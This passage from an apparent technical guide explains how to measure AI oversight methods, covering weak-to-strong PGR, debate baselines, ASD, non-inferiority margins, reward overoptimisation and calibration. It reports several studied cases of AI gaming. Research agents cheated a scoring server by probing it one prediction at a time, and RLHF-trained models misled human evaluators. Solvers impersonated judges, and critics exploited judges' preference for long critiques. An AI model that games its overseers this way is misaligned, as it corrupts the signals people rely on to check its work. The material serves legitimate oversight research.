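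PGR is also unreliable when the gap is small. With 1,000 test questions, chance can move the 87% in the table by about 2 points either way, which changes the PGR by 0.07. Chance can move the 98.6% by only 0.7 points, but that changes the PGR by 0.18, because the whole gap is 4 points. If the small model beats the ceiling, the PGR is meaningless, and the 2024 paper left it blank in those cases. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mainly reported plain accuracy, because differences in PGR between its weak models were not very informative.

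Comparing PGRs across studies is risky too. The 45% PGR for debate training, which the next section covers, uses a different lower baseline, so it is not directly comparable with the 2023 figures.

Finally, measuring the ceiling requires correct answers, which nobody has for the work that most needs oversight. Burns and colleagues met a version of this problem in their experiments. The large model copied more of its teacher's mistakes as training went on. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language tasks, but they could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

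### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents tried to raise the PGR by themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

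Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each had a different starting suggestion and a place to run experiments, and they could share results on a forum. They could also submit predictions to a separate computer, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

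The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The best method scored 0.47 on coding, still about twice what the human researchers' methods achieved. The second method relied on what the student could do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code than mathematics.

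They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. According to Wen and colleagues, the method was among the agents' best, with a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective. They suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. One failed attempt is weak evidence against the method, but it is better evidence against relying on a fixed PGR threshold, because a company that accepted any method with a PGR above 0.7 would have accepted this one and seen no clear improvement.

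The agents also found ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.
- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Some agents trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept whichever version happened to score best.
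- Some recovered the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers disqualified these entries. The first two are the most relevant to an acceptance criterion, because in them the student did well without any supervision from the teacher. PGR measures how good the final model is, so a high score is evidence for an oversight method only if somebody has checked that the method produced it.

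The last two were possible because the agents could request unlimited scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like practice material. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was severe, at around ten over hundreds of hours. The results on mathematics and coding are therefore better evidence than the 0.97.

PGR is still useful for research. It gave the agents a clear target, and they made fast progress towards it. But the 0.97 was measured with only two small models and one kind of question, and it doesn't by itself show how often the student was right.

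### The "safety gap"

Anthropic's follow-up, from August 2026, is the study of ten known failures described earlier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, score each training method by how much of the distance to a perfect result it covers:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The baseline is the model before the new training. On this measure, unlike PGR, a score of 1 always means a perfect benchmark result, but the bottom of the scale still depends on the baseline.

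The combined score for several benchmarks is the geometric mean of the individual scores, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. The agents' best scores ranged from 26% for agreeing with users' false beliefs to 96% for reward hacking.

Closing a large share of the gap can still leave a lot of bad behaviour. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were working on. Chen and colleagues also ran an automated audit, in which one AI model invents situations that tempt another to misbehave and a judge rates the result from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The untrained model scored 7.5 for dishonesty, and the method they selected from the top of the ranking lowered this only to 5.7. A method near the bottom, with a barely positive benchmark score,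 raised the audit score from 7.5 to 8.1.

The phrase "safety gap" comes from their most ambitious experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on an audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

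Comparing 65% with 72% is reasonable because both start from the same early model and use the same audit. But Sonnet 5 had been improving its data against that audit, and the result covers only the ten failures. We also can't tell from the percentages whether either model is safe enough to release. Closing 72% of the gap would leave misbehavior in 2.8% of conversations if the early model had misbehaved in 10%, but in only 0.28% if it had misbehaved in 1%.

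For a similar reason, Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the results of two further experiments on open models. The agents closed 21.6% of the gap in one and 38.7% in the other, but each figure is relative to a different model's starting point.

### Baselines in studies of debate

In studies of debate, the choice of baseline can decide whether debate looks useful. The simplest baseline is an unaided judge, who answers without hearing from any model. This baseline is easy to beat when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. A judge who has not read a story will answer questions about it better after hearing quotations from it, and many methods other than debate could supply the quotations.

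Julian Michael and colleagues introduced a different baseline, called consultancy, in 2023. A single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback. In the original experiment, members of New York University's debating team argued about stories the judges had not read, and the judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. The researchers also had a fixed standard available, the accuracy of someone who had read the story.

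Consultancy can be such a poor method that beating it means little. In a later study, according to the talk, an AI judge believed its consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is right half the time and the judge believes it equally often either way, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, the same as guessing. If that judge would have been right 65% of the time on its own, a debate that brought it to 60% would beat consultancy by 10 points but leave the judge less accurate than with no help.

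A fairer version, open consultancy, lets the adviser argue for the answer it prefers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used it as the baseline for five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. In the debates, one model proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge's score was the average of its F1 on right solutions and its F1 on wrong ones. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

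Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A company considering a full debate should therefore compare it with a single critique, which is cheaper to run. The extra rounds would not have been worth paying for on these problems, although they might still matter in training.

Judges' own earlier answers can also serve as a baseline. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then showed them a debate and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a small change that could be due to chance.

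Debate greatly improved the human judges' accuracy, but they still finished less than 8 points above the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85% before the debate to 79% after it, though the fall could be random variation. Compared with each judge's starting accuracy, debate seems to help people and hurt Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4 was still right much more often than the people.

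### Whether honesty pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to compare. It describes a hypothetical method in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always accepts it. This judge would be very accurate on questions the model can answer, even though no oversight is taking place.

They propose measuring how much better an agent does under the method by arguing for the truth. Testers run the method twice on each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. The agent score difference, or ASD, is

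ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent argues for that answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. If the agent's arguments always convince the judge completely, both are 1 and the ASD is zero.

The coding overseer approves 99% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones. If we treat approval as belief, its ASD is log 0.99 − log 0.10, or about 2.3. The rubber stamp that approves every change is 99% accurate but has an ASD of zero. ASD is therefore a good measure for an overseer whose verdicts serve as a training reward, since a model that does not scheme will still learn whatever earns reward.

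Sudhir and colleagues tested several methods on 100 grade-school math problems. A weak model was the judge, and the agents were stronger models, some with a calculator. The version of ASD used in these tests equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2.

| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
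| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

With the unaided judge, the agent's score depends only on how much the judge already agrees with the agent's answer. Debate beats consultancy by about 1 point or more but beats the unaided judge by less than 0.2 points. A study that reported only the comparison with consultancy would make debate look far more valuable than it was on these problems. Consultancy probably did badly because the judge was easier to mislead when it could talk to the consultant.

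As with PGR, very different overseers can have the same ASD. In the logarithmic version, a judge who believes true arguments with probability 0.4 and false ones with probability 0.3 scores 0.29, the same as a judge with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. ASD is also an average, and a single approval of dangerous code could be enough for a disaster, so Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-scoring questions as well. ASD also relies on today's models being able to argue well for an answer they would not have chosen.

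### Accepting a method that is slightly worse

An AI reviewer that costs the company far less than engineers may be worth using even if it misses slightly more faults. Similarly, when a new drug is cheaper than the standard one or has fewer side effects, medical researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is no more than a chosen margin worse than the standard one.

Testing for a significant difference does not show whether an AI reviewer is worse than human engineers by more than an acceptable margin. Suppose a company tests its engineers and an AI reviewer on 1,000 faults each. The engineers miss 100 and the AI reviewer misses 105. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 points in the AI reviewer's favour to 3.2 points against it. The difference is not significant, but the AI reviewer could still be 3 points worse.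 If the acceptable margin is 2 points, the AI reviewer fails because the interval extends past the margin. With the same miss rates on 5,000 faults each, the interval would end at 1.7 points and the AI reviewer would pass.

Showing non-inferiority takes a large sample. If the AI oversight and the baseline both have a true miss rate of 10%, the company needs to test each on about 3,500 faults to have an 80% chance of a pass.

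To check that safety training had not damaged a model's other abilities, Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on an ability test fell entirely below the original model's. On their 200-problem mathematics test, a model could fall from 60% to 47% and still pass, because the two intervals would overlap. They chose the test sizes to catch real losses, but a rule of this kind gets more lenient as the test gets smaller, whereas a non-inferiority trial gets harder for the new method to pass.

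Researchers set the margin before the trial because almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards. Someone who wanted to use the AI reviewer could see the figure of 3.2 points and argue that 3.5 had always been tolerable.

The margin must also be smaller than the benefit of the existing treatment. Otherwise a new drug could pass while doing no better than a placebo, so researchers often require the new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's benefit. Suppose automatic tests alone would miss 14% of the company's serious faults, and adding the engineers lowers this to 10%. With a margin of 5 points, the company could accept an AI reviewer that left it worse off than the tests alone, whereas a margin of 2 points would keep at least half of the engineers' benefit.

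Careless testing can help a bad method pass. If 20% of the reference answers are wrong, a true deficit of 3 points in accuracy is measured as 1.8, which is inside a 2-point margin. A company that wants to show that a method is better has a reason to remove these errors, because they make its task harder, but a company that only wants to show that a method is not much worse has a reason to leave them in.

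The most serious danger is that small losses add up over several replacements, a problem medical researchers call "biocreep". Suppose the company replaces its reviewer once a year and compares each new one only with the last. The engineers miss 10% of serious faults, the first AI reviewer 12%, the second 14%, and so on. Every replacement stays within the 2-point margin, but after five of them the miss rate is 20%, twice the engineers' rate.

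The usual remedy is to compare every new method with the original one, but for code review this may not be possible for long. Engineers who no longer review code lose practice, and even those who continue may become less careful. At the company that doubled its output with AI, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, so matching a human reviewer may have become easier. The company could save its engineers' verdicts from the first year, but those verdicts concern faults made by an older model.

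A fixed limit, such as a maximum miss rate of 12% for any replacement, does not depend on keeping the old reviewers. But a limit on the miss rate would not be enough if the amount of work grows. Suppose the coding model starts to submit 20,000 changes a week with the same share of faults. A reviewer that still misses 10% of serious faults would then let through 20 a week instead of ten. At $1,000 each, these would cost twice the company's $10,000 budget, although a comparison of miss rates would show no change.

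## Whether the oversight signal stays accurate when a model is trained on it

After a company accepts an overseer, both the amount of work and the kinds of faults in its coding model can change. If the company trains the model on the overseer's verdicts, the faults will shift towards the kinds that the overseer misses.

Suppose that in one week the overseer catches all 90 ordinary serious faults and misses all ten unusual ones, such as errors that appear only when two servers' clocks disagree, so its miss rate is 10%. Training penalises the ordinary faults but rewards the unusual ones, so after a few months the model produces 20 ordinary faults a week and 40 unusual ones. The overseer now misses 40 faults out of 60, or 67%. If the company reruns its original test, it will still measure 10%, because neither the overseer nor the test has changed.

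A rising miss rate can also be harmless. If training had removed 80 of the ordinary faults and left the unusual ones alone, the overseer would miss 10 of the remaining 20 faults, a miss rate of 50%, but no more faults would get through than before. The company therefore needs to track the number of missed faults as well as the rate.

(Whether flawed rewards also make a model seek reward in general is a separate question.)

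### What a fixed test set leaves out

Developers usually test a reward model (a model that scores outputs for training) by checking how often it ranks pairs of outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these outputs may differ greatly from those of the model being trained, which are the only ones the reward model will score during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says a reward model has to stay reliable on the outputs that optimisation will lead the model to produce.

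A judge can also do well on average but fail to compare several attempts at the same task, which many training methods rely on it to do. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one prompt. The best answer has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four its top score, so one is picked at random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The same judge could still look accurate across a whole dataset just by telling easy prompts from hard ones.

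Training can work well despite many random errors in the oversight signal. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites earlier work in which errors in up to 20% of verdicts reduced performance by less than one point. In its own experiments, reward hacking increased when the same mistake earned reward on many different prompts. So an overseer that makes random mistakes on 5% of changes may be safer to train on than one that always approves changes with a certain kind of comment, even if few changes contain such comments today.

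Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured exactly how far a checker's score diverged from the true score when a model was trained on it. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and a program could work out every correct reason. They trained the model on the scores of a lenient checker, which checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant reasons, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The lenient score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

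They had also audited the checkers before training, measuring how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations (21% of the time for the lenient checker) and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Together with a short pilot run, these two measurements predicted which type of failure would follow, but not how much damage it would do. A company could run this test first with few resources, though it can only cover tricks that somebody has thought to put in the audit.

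### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known curves showing how a training signal fails as a model is optimised against it. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they use the proxy's scores to update the model itself.

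They measured how far optimisation had moved the model with

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

Here π is the optimised policy, π_init is the original one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two differ in the outputs they are likely to produce. The gold score R, counted from the starting point, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

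The constant α reflects how much real improvement the proxy brings at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. Both constants differ between the two methods. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, and after that the model is worse than it was before training.

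Optimization pressure from best-of-n selection grows slowly with n, because the KL divergence from the original model is only log n − (n − 1)/n. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises d, the square root of that divergence, from 2.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The results partly support ordinary held-out tests. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same held-out error were about equally robust, whatever their size. But the experiment left out the errors people make when they give feedback. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they are now several generations old.

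### Human evaluators after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also makes a model's mistakes harder for people to see. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers about a long text and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each output. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

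| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The miss rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to training removing the easy mistakes.

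For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available, which imitated how the evaluators checked code. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests, whereas its wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. They spent slightly longer checking it (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and still made more mistakes.

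When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the trained model misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the problem. They also tried a detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write sabotaged code, but it did little better than chance on their own models. A company can't assume that a tool for catching deliberate deception will catch misleading work from a model that does not scheme.

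More time or better evaluators might have changed the result, but a company that gives its reviewers five minutes per change sets a similar time limit.

### Measuring the judge during training

Approval rates alone would have made these models look better. Researchers often track a judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four combinations of verdict and truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

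TP (true positives) is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP (false positives) is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN (false negatives) is the number of correct answers it rejects. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at two points in training and gets 600 right both times.

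| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 540 of 600 | 590 of 600 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 89% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Someone who looked only at the approval rate would think the model had improved greatly, but it is no more accurate, and the judge has become much less useful.

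Like kappa, MCC treats missed faults and false alarms alike. Both measures also depend on how common wrong answers are, so they can fall even when the judge has not got worse. If the model improved to 900 correct answers and the judge kept its early error rates, MCC would drop from 0.71 to 0.56. The effect is small when accuracy changes little, and with the same error rates, going from 65% to 75% correct lowers MCC only from 0.70 to 0.68.

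### Training with debate

Most debate experiments don't train the debaters further, so they can't show whether debate keeps a judge accurate when models are trained on its judgments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

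They compared three kinds of training:

- In the baseline, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- In debate, a critic first comments on the solution. The solver's reward is the share of eight judge votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the rest. The same model learns both roles.
- In training on true rewards, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. This gives an approximate ceiling.

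The first two kinds of training did not use the correct answers, which served only to measure the results on problems kept out of training.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True rewards | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, a gain of two points. Its advantage after the peak matters more, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training. In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily and accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

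The baseline solver learned to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the solver did not learn to add these comments, but it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because doing so earned no reward.

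The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. The baseline's MCC now fell fastest, while debate's fell more slowly and held up best when the solver could also reply to the critic. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to that of debate under the normal judge, but it gave no advantage when the judge was at full strength.

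Debate worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers therefore penalised critiques above 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think a debater will exploit the judge unless something like this prevents it. However, a short limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

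The size of the benefit is uncertain. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The debate solver had therefore been optimized less at the same training step, which could explain part of its slower decline. The researchers pooled four debate runs and three baseline runs, but had only one run with true rewards. They estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

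### Why similar experiments came out differently

A second team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, and its critics exploited the judge. They attacked every solution in harsh language, whether or not the solution was correct. In a four-turn version, some critics first agreed with a solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising.

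A judge can give many wrong verdicts and still be useful for training, as long as correct answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge is right only half the time and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is about 0.21, but a correct answer earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A company could train a model with this judge but could not use it as a filter, because it would reject 80% of correct answers.

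Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied debate without training. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, it collected 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then used best-of-n selection to imitate increasingly skilled debaters. When the judge chose programs without a critic, stronger selection raised the approval rate and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic largely removed this problem, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques brought most of the benefit.

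| | Kenton and colleagues | Second team | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n selection |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdicts |
| Questions solved at the start | About two thirds | Most | At most 60% |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens (several hundred words) | One to three paragraphs |
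| Judge exploited by the critic | Little, with word limits | Severely | Not clearly |

The length of the critiques is probably the most important difference between the two training experiments, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same takeover when they removed their length limit. The difficulty of the problems may also matter. If 95% of solutions are correct, only one debate in 20 contains a real mistake, so the critic can increase its reward mainly by discrediting correct work. If two thirds are correct, a third of debates contain a real mistake. Rejections of correct solutions also rose more slowly when the second team used a stronger judge. Giving the critic the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the basic form of the Google DeepMind debates also ended with the critic.

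The findings also differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough, whereas in preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. Reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works on every question, as it did with the solver that impersonated the judge, while best-of-n selection only chooses among answers to one question at a time. A fixed critic might therefore withstand selection among 20 answers but fail after thousands of training steps. Arcadia Alignment treats its method as a screening test that a debate design should pass before full training.

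Carro and colleagues, who reviewed the training experiments, consider debate promising but judge exploitation unsolved. All this evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Persuasive but wrong arguments may do more damage where there is no correct answer to check them against.

### How far to train in a test

A company that plans to use an overseer as a reward should train a model on it for longer than it intends to in real use. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much further to go. If x is the distance travelled divided by the distance at the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains under reinforcement learning is x(1 − log x).

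| Distance, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

In these experiments, distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A test that runs 25% past the planned length could therefore miss the problem. If the peak came exactly at the planned length, that test would show a loss of only 3% of the gain, while a test of twice the planned length would show a loss of 39%. If accuracy at twice the planned length has lost no more than about a tenth of its best gain, the planned length is probably no more than three quarters of the way to the peak.

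Stopping too early also loses less of the gain than stopping too late. Training for half the ideal time loses 15% of it, while training for twice the ideal time loses 39%.

The formula is only a guide to how long the test should run. It describes frozen reward models from 2022, and a newer model may suddenly learn a trick. The company should repeat the test with several random starting points and use the same learning rate, task mix and model as the real training.

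At each checkpoint, the company should plot the approval rate against the true accuracy of new outputs, along with the miss rate, false alarm rate and number of missed faults. It should also break the results down by kind of fault, because a specific failure can become more common while overall success rises, as *CriticHack* (2026) describes in robot training. The results at the end of the test matter more than those at the peak, because in real use people may not know when the peak occurs.

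For example, if the company planned to train for 1,000 steps, it could test the overseer over 2,000. It would accept the overseer only if, in each of three runs, the overseer never approved more than the original ten serious faults per 10,000 changes, and accuracy at the end had lost no more than a tenth of its largest gain.

For this test, the company needs the model's own faults from each checkpoint, because planted faults stay the same as the model learns. If 1% of the model's changes are faulty, the company would have to check about 40,000 changes to find 400 faults. On tasks so hard that half of the attempts fail, it would have to check only about 800. The results would then apply only to hard tasks, but a shortcut also has the greatest advantage over honest work on those tasks.

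### When nobody has the true answers

If the real task has no true answers to check against, the company can run the training test on a similar task that does, as the debate researchers did with mathematics. It can also score outputs from the real task a second time. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robots, recommends using one judge for training and a panel of others that the policy has never trained against.

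In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a training judge mark answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

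| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of criteria and the stronger one on about 92%. The fixed test identified the better judge, but it did not show that only one judge's errors would multiply during training.

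The researchers could not use the training judge's score to decide when to stop training, because it was highest at or near the end of every run. They found a signal in the model's own probabilities that took fewer resources than the panel. They showed the model the criteria, let it write answers, and then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four runs.

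But a panel can miss the same flaws as the training judge. Even with the stronger judge, models that marked answers against the criteria rated the trained model higher, while models that judged overall quality without the criteria rated the untrained one higher. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A company should therefore include some judges who do not use its criteria.

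It could also have senior engineers examine 200 approved changes from each checkpoint. If they found no serious faults, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of approved changes were seriously faulty. This check would reveal a large drop in the judge's accuracy, but the sample is too small to show whether the fault rate had doubled from its usual ten in 10,000 to 20.

### Judges that learn during training

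Some developers object that a frozen judge is an unfair test, because in practice they can keep retraining the judge on the model's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve. If developers divide the training into k equal stretches and retrain the judge before each one, the reinforcement learning curve becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining the judge k times then moves the peak k times further away, so four retrainings would allow four times as much optimisation. This assumes that every new judge is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which can hold only up to some limit.

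Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with small models. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, and keeping the data from all earlier rounds helped a great deal. But gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every design they tried.

In their experiment, the new labels came from a gold reward model, which was right by definition. *VeriCUA* (2026) updates a judge of computer-use agents with outcomes that a program can check. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), corrections based on audits during training reversed a decline in a language model's correctness. All three had a trusted source of new labels. If the labels came from hurried people like those in the 2024 study, each update could train the judge to accept the mistakes those people had just missed.

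The objection is therefore right that a judge only has to stay accurate until its next update, not throughout training. But the people or programs that supply the new labels have to detect the model's newest faults. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to work better than updates as models improve, because the critic improves along with the solver, but nobody has yet shown this on tasks without checkable answers.

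A company that plans to update its overseer every 250 steps could test both requirements. It would first train for 500 steps without an update, to cover the case where an update comes late. It would then run the full cycle, with reviewers labeling each change in their usual five minutes. It would compare their labels with senior engineers' answers, which would be hidden from both the reviewers and the overseer.

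## Whether the overseer knows when it is likely to be wrong

Even an overseer that stays accurate during training will give some wrong verdicts. These do less harm if the overseer can tell which verdicts are doubtful and pass the changes they concern to another judge. Researchers call this abstention, and it relies on the overseer's confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that its verdict is right.

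### Calibration

An overseer is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. To check this, the company can group verdicts by confidence and measure the accuracy of each group. A graph of accuracy against confidence, called a reliability curve, is a diagonal line if the overseer is calibrated.

Suppose a new overseer judges all 10,000 changes in a week and gets 400 wrong.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Accuracy |
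|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 25 | 99.5% |
| 99% | 3,000 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 97% | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 220 | 78% |

The overseer is overconfident in every group, especially where it is least confident. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by group size, is 2.35 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.036, and a perfect score is zero. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a wrong verdict adds 0.81 to the sum and a right one adds 0.01.

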